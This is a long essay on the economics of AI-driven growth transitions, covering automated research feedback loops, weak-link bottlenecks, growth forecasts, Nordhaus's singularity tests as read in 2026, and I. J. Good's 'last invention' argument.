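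This would explain why Roodman's accelerating curve overestimates recent growth. It is less certain that the loop worked as Davidson describes before 1880, because Garfinkel found little evidence of steady acceleration before the industrial era.

Whether artificial researchers would make growth accelerate depends on capital's share, α, and on r, the long-run percentage improvement in technology when research effort grows by 1 percent. The value of r takes into account that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

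Suppose that machines do all the research but people still do some of the work in production. A 1 percent rise in output pays for 1 percent more machines in both research and production. The added machines in production then raise output by α percent, and those in research raise it by r percent. If α + r is greater than 1, each round of growth leads to a larger one, and output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. If the sum is less than 1, the rounds get smaller.

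Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, from a study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Capital's share would therefore have to exceed 0.68, about twice its present level. That is a demanding condition, but it does not require machines to do everything. Automating research alone may not be enough, since capital's present share of 0.33 and r add up to only 0.65. Trammell and Korinek agree, though they expect a temporary surge as investment in automated research rises.

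The true value of r may be higher. Researchers' average ability seems to have fallen as their numbers grew, and companies could avoid this problem by running many copies of their best AI model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that allowing for this decline raises r to about 0.6, which would reduce the necessary capital share to 0.4. They also cite estimates of r of more than 1 for AI software and about 5 for computer chips. If these are right, progress in those fields could accelerate even if the rest of the economy stayed the same.

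Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers, and the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* examines how research in one field affects research in others. In a simple simulation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Better software makes research in other fields more productive, and the higher output funds still more research.

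Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the probability that each of three feedback loops would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating: about 50 percent for better AI software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for the production of more chips. These are judgments about AI progress rather than economic growth, and AI progress could accelerate without economic output doing the same.

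Automated research could still run into limits. Aghion and colleagues argue that AI may be better at making discoveries, but it cannot change how many there are to make. They also describe how faster invention could discourage investment. If a new product becomes obsolete within months, its developer has little time to recover its costs. In their model, speeding up the part of research that machines can do makes companies invest less in the part that still needs people, and growth can fall. This effect should be weaker for publicly funded research, which does not depend on profits.

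AI research needs more than researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies possible shortages of data, of computing power for experiments and training, and of people for any steps that AI cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI models must become more capable and also need less computing power to run. Otherwise, the same computers can support only a fixed number of artificial researchers, which in the paper's model is not enough to keep progress growing exponentially.

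### The tasks that remain

Suppose a job takes a hundred hours and machines make ninety of those hours unnecessary. A worker still has to spend the other ten, so they can complete ten jobs in the time one job used to take, however fast the machines become. Similarly, if 90 percent of the economy's tasks became instant and nothing could replace the rest, output would rise at most tenfold.

Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a common step in scientific calculations. A computer can do this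 almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The tenfold limit applies only if the automated tasks cannot substitute for the others at all. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output would rise if machines supplied unlimited amounts of the automated tasks and everyone moved to the tasks that were left. Their formula is f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the fraction of tasks left to people, ρ = 1 − 1/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It gives these increases:

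| Tasks left to people | No substitution | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Output rises partly because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. If automated services can partly replace human ones, having plenty of them also makes up for a shortage of human services, as cheap online lessons could partly make up for a shortage of teachers.

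It is uncertain which column of the table to use. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is between 0.45 and 0.87, which would make the gains very large. But *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) points out that this differs from the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms also move tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The figures on the left may therefore be more realistic.

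The increases also assume unlimited machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. AI would need many more chips to supply anything close to unlimited labour.

A tenfold rise in output would be enormous but not necessarily a transition. Spread over twenty years, it would mean growth of about 12 percent a year, and over fifty years less than 5 percent. Once the output of the automated tasks was abundant, growth would again depend on how quickly people could do the other tasks. Growth would stay high only if machines kept taking over the remaining tasks.

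Even continued automation might not be enough to drive a transition. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent, but growth settles at a steady rate and capital receives only about a third of income, much as in the twentieth century. This happens because automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the few things that still need human labour.

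This result depends on the pace of automation. If the last human tasks are automated by some definite date, the bottleneck disappears. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automating these last tasks would bring the largest gains, because each one limits everything else. If the same number of tasks were automated each year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast at the end.

Checking the work of machines may be one of the last tasks left to people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if AI did 99 percent of the work and people had to do the remaining 1 percent, verifying what AI did, that 1 percent would prevent runaway growth. But by the formula above, output could still rise a hundredfold, even without any substitution.

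### Forecasts from a tenth of a point to infinity

Jones and Tonetti used American economic history to estimate how much weak links matter. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they describe as "heroic". They then calculated that if machines had done the same tasks in 2023 as in 1950, but had still improved at their actual rate, private businesses would have lost 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity.

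This partly supports the argument for a transition, because automation seems to have caused most productivity growth. But growth did not accelerate during that time. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improve much faster than people and that the tasks people still perform limit overall growth.

They made two forecasts with a model in which machines gradually take over production and research. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. The forecasts are preliminary and have already changed a good deal. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports earlier figures from the same paper, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable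 only after 2100.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even the faster forecast puts automation too late. That forecast has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, while the blog's author expects at least 30 percent. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. They base their simulation on recent trends in AI, whereas Jones and Tonetti use decades of economic history. AI's abilities have recently improved much faster than past automation would suggest, but the economic history, unlike the AI trends, includes evidence of how much work remains after a machine learns to do part of a job.

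The lowest well-known estimate is Acemoglu's. According to Jones and Tonetti, he calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the midpoint of his estimates for total output is a gain of 1.25 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. That rate would match the low estimate of computing's past contribution but would be far from a transition.

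These estimates show that AI could be useful to millions of people and still have little effect on growth if it changes only a small part of economic activity. They do not refute the argument, because they cover a single decade and leave out most of what AI could do for research. Acemoglu's estimate also predates models that can finish a week's work.

In 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He estimated a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and a more than one-third chance that it would then produce such growth, and multiplied the two. The first figure now looks too low. Raising it to 80 percent, for example, and leaving the second at one third would give about 27 percent. We have learned less from progress in AI about the second figure, which depends on bottlenecks outside the technology.

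Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. They considered nine objections, including regulation, unreliable AI and a shortage of natural resources, and judged most of them unlikely to prevent it. On resources, they note that the earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Regulation could delay automation, but they doubt that governments could maintain strict limits everywhere for decades. Britain, for example, tried to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, but smugglers defeated the ban.

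Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, together they can be serious. If each of the nine had an independent 10 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that at least one would do so would be 61 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the chances are not independent. Unreliable AI, slow automation and a preference for human service all matter more if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so these objections would tend to succeed or fail together. But then one mistake about substitution could make several of their replies wrong at once.

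## How fast a transition would come, and how to tell that it has begun

If machines replace most human labour, the change could take a few years or most of a century. Economists have tried to estimate the speed from earlier transitions and from how long businesses took to adopt particular inventions. They have also worked out which statistics should change first.

### The speed of earlier transitions

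Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took centuries. In *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024), Crawford guesses from this pattern that AI will take decades. He counts from the first practical machine, which for steam was the engine Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to power ships and locomotives. Two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses. His engine could only move back and forth, and it burned so much fuel that it paid only where energy was cheap, as at a coal mine. Steam engines never became light enough for most fields, so farms had to wait for the internal combustion engine. Railways even increased the demand for horses at first, because horses carried the goods from the station.

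Hanson instead measures how long the growth rate of the whole economy takes to change. In Cato Unbound's *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*, he points out that each transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, so the next should take less than fifteen years. His fitted model is consistent with this pattern, with the change to farming taking about 2,400 years and the change to industry about 430. But the change to farming took about 1 percent of the previous doubling time, while the change to industry took nearly half. With today's doubling time of 23 years, those fractions give estimates from three months to eleven years.

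Crawford's and Hanson's estimates conflict less than they appear to. Engineers have been developing electronic computers for about eighty years, so several decades of Crawford's timeline have already passed. A decade of rapidly rising growth could still come at the end of computing's long, slow spread.

*The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson, 2004) gives an example of how such a decade might go. In it, the world economy grows by 6 percent in 2039 and 2040, give or take half a point, and the increase in 2041 is within that usual variation. Growth reaches 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. The excess over 6 percent roughly quadruples every year, so the first clear sign comes about four years before growth reaches 500 percent.

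### Why economies absorb inventions slowly

Six years earlier, Hanson was much more doubtful in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998). He started from the return investors require to save. He put this at about 3 percent a year for waiting, plus the growth rate of consumption per person, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. When consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, investors require 5 percent. If it grew by 20 percent, they would require 23 percent, and no project would be funded unless its expected return was at least that high.

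An invention that makes a few projects extremely profitable does not have this effect, because companies race to be first and use up most of the extra return by starting earlier than they otherwise would. An invention has to improve almost every kind of investment to raise the return on the worst project, and bottlenecks make that difficult. In 1998, for example, computers were quickly getting cheaper, but firms could not train people who understood both computers and a particular business any faster. Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to bring very fast growth quickly, though all technologies together might do so in about a century and a half.

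Hal Finney, who reposted Hanson's 2004 essay, asked how the two arguments fitted together. They probably fit because the later essay is about a much broader invention. A machine that could do nearly every job would raise the return on nearly every project, which is the condition Hanson set in 1998. If the machine could do only office work, building sites and hospitals would still lack workers, so that condition would not be met.

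The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about today's AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan describes limits on how fast people can invent methods, turn them into products and get others to use them. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work, which it can do only where someone has adopted it. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. Firms must also reorganise, as they did for electric motors, and sometimes laws and customs have to change.

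This argument is weaker for work that a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming, than for work like running a hospital ward, where nobody can judge the result in a few seconds. A model can practise on a huge number of mathematics or programming problems without any customers, and AI has improved fastest at this kind of task.

### How fast AI is spreading

AI has some advantages over steam and electricity, since it reaches people through phones and laptops they already own and developers can improve it for every user at once. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT launched, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, up from 31 percent a year earlier,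 according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Electricity did not supply half the power in American factories until 37 years after the first large power station opened.

The comparison overstates AI adoption because it counts a worker who uses AI occasionally the same as one who uses it all day. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used AI every day. Narayanan reports that 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Carollo and colleagues also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

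Narayanan estimates that this much use raises output per hour by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people produce about 25 percent more in the hours when they use AI. If they used it the same way in every working hour, output per hour would rise by 25 percent, or about ten years of ordinary growth. Even very fast adoption of AI as an assistant would therefore not cause a transition.

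Replacing people is different from making them more productive. The economist William Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft, in which cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes the need for pilots. Surveys of how many people use AI can't show which kind of change is happening, and counts of the hours people spend using AI leave out the work an AI agent does alone.

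### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what the statistics should show if computing were about to cause explosive growth, which he dated from the point when the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. In his model, labour grows slowly or not at all, while computers and software, which he calls information capital, improve quickly. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to

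(AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where AK is the amount of capital adjusted for its quality and L is labour. Suppose that capital starts with a third of income and that quality-adjusted capital per worker rises tenfold. If σ is 1.25, capital's share rises to 44 percent. If σ is 0.8, it falls to 22 percent.

Growth accelerates when σ is above 1, because the input that improves fastest makes up a growing share of the economy. If σ is below 1, growth per person eventually slows to nothing, however good computers become. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a σ of 1.25 in which capital improved by 10 percent a year, and growth became extremely fast after about seventy years. Wage growth also accelerated, even as labour's share of income fell towards zero.

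Nordhaus derived five tests from the model and added a sixth, for productivity growth that official statistics miss. Two of the six were weakly positive. Capital's share of American income had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and information capital was becoming a larger part of all capital. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share passes 80 percent. At the recent rate, capital would reach that share in 2100, give or take twenty years.

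He also found that consumers were not shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly getting cheaper, which would raise growth without any change in how firms produce. In data on 89 kinds of goods and services going back to 1929, those with the fastest-falling prices tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending.

*Are we approaching the singularity*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts some of the results as evidence against a singularity soon but still gives one a meaningful chance. That seems reasonable, because Nordhaus called his projections primitive, and extending a straight line is a poor way to forecast a process that is supposed to accelerate.

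### The tests in 2026

Brynjolfsson's group, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now runs a monthly version of these tests in *Tracking the economic singularity*. It compares 12 indicators with the range predicted from their behaviour up to 2019. A value above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above the 95th as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the group saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

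Six of the 12 indicators were above the 80th percentile, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But three of those six measure how much of the capital stock consists of computers, software or research, so the result is less striking than it sounds. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have also been rising for a long time. The Stanford group deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence, so an indicator can score strongly even if nothing has changed recently.

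| Nordhaus's test | His result | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | Unclear; σ is close to 1 | No reliable current estimate |
| Productivity growth is rising | No; it peaked in the 1950s | Back to its post-war average |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Yes; labour's share is at a record low |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No; the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Not in the Stanford tracker |
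| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | Yes, on an old trend |
| Statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No; industries outside computing showed no surge | Not yet in the Stanford tracker |

The Stanford group dropped the capital-output test because automation could move the ratio either way. The ratio would rise if firms built up a lot of machines before automation raised output much. It would fall once machines did most of the work, because each unit of capital would then produce more and more.

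**Productivity.** American output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

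Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He estimates that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025 and thinks firms are starting to "harvest" their earlier hidden investment, as the J-curve predicts (Fortune, 2026). Carollo and colleagues think the improvement mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. The timing supports them, since the period of faster growth includes almost three years before ChatGPT. Growth in the latest year was also no higher than Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025, so productivity is not yet accelerating.

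Labour's share of US gross domestic income, counting pay and benefits, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the full year is similar, it will be the first since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate measure for businesses outside farming was 52.7 percent, the lowest since 1947.

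Most of this fall came before today's AI. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that the Bureau's measure was 63.9 percent in early 2000. Since then it has fallen by about 0.4 points a year, and at that pace it would reach 20 percent in a little under eighty years, close to Nordhaus's date. But it fell by a full point between the first and third quarters of 2026, a pace that would bring it to 20 percent in about sixteen years. Two quarters cannot establish a trend, especially when profits are rising quickly, as they were in 2026, but several more years of decline at this rate would be much harder to explain as an ordinary boom.

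Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

This spending has raised output surprisingly little. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data centres had added about 0.3 percent to GDP by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. About three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. The estimates count the building of data centres and the extra spending by richer shareholders, but not any gain from using AI.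 Furman finds the signs of such a gain "debatable and not large."

Investment is better evidence of what companies expect. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, point out that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They calculate that the spending fits a possible boom in which productivity rises about 2.7 times in the AI sector, a very large gain but not one for the whole economy.

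**Interest rates.** Hanson's 1998 essay implies that investors who expected explosive growth would demand very high returns before lending money. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the inflation-adjusted interest rate on ten-year US government bonds. In July, the lab considered the rate high enough to be mild evidence of a transition, after rating it neutral in an earlier update. The rate was still within its historical range, so bond investors do not seem to expect a transition in the next ten years. They could be wrong, as many AI forecasters have been.

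### Signs from research

Research has changed far more than the economy. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. That is about sixteen times the previous record rate of four in a year.

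An increase of that size in world economic growth would count as a transition. But mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks, because it needs no laboratory, factory or customer, and a computer can often check the result.

In software, AI has sped up coding much more than it has increased output, because a release also depends on other work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If writing code took about 36 percent of the work behind a release and AI made only that part 2.8 times as fast, releases would increase by about 30 percent. The real causes are probably more complicated, but the calculation shows that the two figures are compatible. It does not explain the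 downloads, which are a separate problem because people have only so much use for new software.

The speed of a transition depends most on AI research, because AI that improves AI could shorten every later step. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes that AI systems would mark a break with the past if they substantially improved their own training or evaluation without human oversight. They have not clearly reached that point, because people still choose the research questions and judge many of the results. Makrehchi also suggests watching whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress. The amount companies are spending on data centres suggests that computing power still does.

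### Which way forecasters have erred

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and superforecasters (people with good records in forecasting contests) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath test would be 32 percent by the end of the year, but it was 94 percent by September.

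This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI's abilities will soon level off. It is weaker evidence about economic growth, because the predictions Todd described were about AI and the companies that make it. Those companies' $100 billion equals only about 0.3 percent of American GDP. Some economists who forecast computing's effect on the whole economy, including Jovanovic and Rousseau, erred in the other direction.

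In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person could "in our time", but that productivity would keep rising without accelerating much. Nordhaus thinks these predictions contradict each other, since machines that could do everything would greatly speed up growth. Simon expected such machines far too early, but 2026 does roughly combine rapid progress in AI with ordinary productivity growth.

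### A boom or a transition?

The economic signs so far would fit the start of either one:

| Sign | Early years of either | Ordinary technology boom | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Grows at about its old rate, or dips | Grows by about 3% a year for a decade, then slows | Grows by 5%, then 10%, and keeps accelerating |
| Labour's share of income | Drifts down | Moves by a few points as profits rise and fall | Keeps falling, towards 20% or less |
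| Spending on computing | Surges | Falls back once firms have built enough | Keeps growing, because extra output pays for more |
| Real interest rates | Edge up | Rise by a point or so | Rise with growth, into double figures |
| Research | Speeds up where computers can check the answer | Stays fast in a few fields | Speeds up in fields that need experiments, and new products follow |

The middle column for output per hour comes from the computer boom of 1995 to 2004. Anyone who called that boom a transition in 2000 could have cited several more years of good figures as support.

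The faster AI's contribution to growth increases, the less warning economists would get from the statistics. Suppose that people first notice the contribution when it adds half a percentage point to world growth, the size of a normal yearly fluctuation in Hanson's example. Raising growth tenfold takes about 28 points, so the contribution would have to double almost six times. That would take about 29 years if it doubled every five years, but about three if it quadrupled every year, as in Hanson's example. In the faster case, the transition would be well advanced before economists could rule out another boom like that of the 1990s.

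## What "the last invention" could mean

Even if economists were sure that a transition had begun, they would not know whether it was the last. People who expect AI to end the series of transitions often call it "the last invention". The phrase comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and Bletchley Park codebreaker, who made a narrower claim with it than most people who have used it since.

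### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has three steps:

1. Machines can exceed people at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. Such machines will therefore design better machines, which will design better ones again.

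Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The condition matters because a method of control is itself an invention. Unless the machine supplies one, people will have to come up with at least one more invention themselves. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), doubted that the condition could hold, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Good put the machine's value to the world at about a million times that of the economist J. M. Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain". It might help humanity to survive indefinitely, or it might make people redundant.

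Good also wrote "need", not "will". People could go on inventing for pleasure, much as they still play chess against one another.

### How the premises stand in 2026

Good was wrong about the date but right about much of the method. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed that such a machine would arrive in 1978, and three years later he thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2000. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from positive and negative reinforcement and was good with language, which is a fair description of today's leading models.

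The first premise has much more support than it had two years ago. Good considered the possibility that machines would hit a ceiling, able to retrieve information, translate and write uninspired poetry but not to do anything that needed real intelligence. He thought this unlikely, and AI systems have now passed that ceiling by solving famous open problems in mathematics. But the premise covers every intellectual task, so it is false if people remain better at even one. People are still better at choosing what to study and judging whether the results are any good.

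The second premise is true of software, which a machine can write and test without help, as AI already does for much of the leading AI companies' code. It is only partly true of computer chips, because somebody has to manufacture a new design before anyone can use it.

The third step requires each generation of machines to find the next improvement easily enough. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give an example of how this could fail. The first automated researchers build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors manage an improvement of only 1.5 times. If the gain kept halving, to 1.25 times and then 1.125, the improvements together would multiply performance less than fivefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that better software alone would avoid this slowdown.

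Good's conclusion does not strictly depend on an intelligence explosion, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task is already a better inventor than any person, even if it never builds a successor. The explosion would increase the amount of inventing that machines could do. If only one such machine existed and it cost as much to run as a space programme, its owners would give it the most valuable problems and leave the rest to people.

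Good answered one version of this objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He may have been right, but human inventors would become unnecessary only once machines were also cheap enough to work on every problem anyone wanted to solve.

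### Would people have nothing left to invent?

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that AI will be the last invention, even if machines learn to do any mental task. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* (2026), he applies the idea of weak links to discovery. AI may find a promising drug quickly, but the drug helps nobody until it passes clinical trials, regulators approve it and a factory can make it in quantity. Frey expects people to move to these later stages, where judgment and practical know-how matter most.

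This is a good reason to think people will still have work to do. It is a weaker objection to Good's claim, which was about inventing. For example, a doctor who runs the trial of a drug that a machine designed has not invented the drug.

Frey's point about know-how is harder to answer. Henry Ford's main achievement with the Model T was how he organised production, and delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited his factories because they could not learn his methods from a blueprint. If workers develop part of an invention on the factory floor, they will go on inventing for as long as they work there. Robots doing the same work could gain the same experience, so this objection is strongest while physical work still needs people.

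Frey also argues that a machine would have to outperform people who use the machine, not just people working alone. His example is Go. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into positions unlike those they had trained on.

A program with that weakness does not surpass people in every part of the game, so it would not meet Good's definition. The example therefore counts against his first premise, not the reasoning that follows from it. Still, if such a weakness can stay hidden in a game with a few simple rules, a similar weakness in a machine that does scientific research could be much harder to find.

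### Why the other two meanings do not follow

Even if Good was right about everything, new general-purpose technologies could keep appearing. For example, machines could take over all invention in 2040 and produce one every year from then on. This would not have surprised Good, who expected later machines to work in ways he could not foresee and asked, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

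The same machines could also cause more than one transition. World economic growth might rise from 3 to 30 percent a year as the machines replaced human labour. A century later, they might invent a method of production that doubled the economy every month. The second change would be a transition by any standard, and no human would have helped invent the method behind it.

People could also run out of general-purpose inventions and still invent other things. In a society that had found every technology with uses across the economy, amateurs could still design better corkscrews.

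### Technological maturity

Good's conclusion leads to the other two only if there is a reason to think machines will run out of things to invent. The usual reason is that they would soon reach technological maturity, a state in which working technology exists for nearly every capability that physics allows and anyone wants. The fully automated economy Crawford describes is in this state once its research has ended. Charles Jones, whom Crawford quotes, thought such a future sounded like science fiction.

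The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful statement in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His Technological Completion Conjecture is that people or their successors will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. By technology he means any useful know-how that people can pass on, which includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors.

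Bostrom illustrates the conjecture by comparing the space of possible capabilities to a box, and research to sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines which corners fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Similarly, a government that funds medicine instead of spaceflight will get medicines sooner, but spaceflight will come eventually, if only because progress in other fields will one day make it easy.

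The picture assumes that the box is finite and that the pouring continues. Bostrom also describes two ways the conjecture could be false even if research never stopped. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or nobody might ever develop a technology that is within reach and is the only way to get some important capability.

An associate editor of the book that contained Good's 1962 essay raised a similar doubt in a note at the end of the essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a very long time. The note's example, psychical research, is a poor one, but the general point holds because we don't know how much easier intelligence makes a problem.

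If the conjecture is true, general-purpose inventions must eventually end. A general-purpose technology makes many other inventions possible, and once people have every important capability, no important inventions are left to make possible. The conjecture does not depend on who does the research, and it does not include a date. Human researchers would also develop all these capabilities if they kept working for long enough, so AI matters to this argument only because it might make the end come soon.

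Transitions could continue after maturity. Bostrom points out that a society may have a capability and not use it, so the last transition could come after the last invention if people put off using some technology or if the economy first had to grow large enough for it. After that transition, no new technology could raise the growth rate many times over.

General-purpose invention could also end for worse reasons, such as extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or a lasting ban on research. In each case, most possible general-purpose inventions would remain unmade.

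### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most detailed argument that machines would speed up research enormously. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold. This is because each year the systems become about ten times cheaper to run and the stock of computers for running them grows 2.5-fold. AI's growth adds little to total research effort while its share is small, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows nearly as fast as AI's contribution.

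They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. A simple sum shows why the number is so large. If human effort grows by 4 percent a year, the next hundred years will contain about 1,240 times as much research as this year. To fit all of it into ten years, effort must slightly more than double every year, reaching about 630 times its first-year level in the tenth year.

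This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much in a year. If they get in one another's way, so that four times as many do only twice as much, effort must nearly triple every year and reach about 17,000 times its starting level.

AI could meet even that requirement if recent trends roughly continued. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, companies can no longer train larger models and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year after AI matches people, or about ten million-fold in a decade. That is enough for more than three hundred years of progress, according to their model.

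The arithmetic is therefore less doubtful than its starting point, which is when AI systems can do almost all the mental work of research as well as people. AI had not reached that point by late 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected it to do so within two decades and thought it could happen much sooner.

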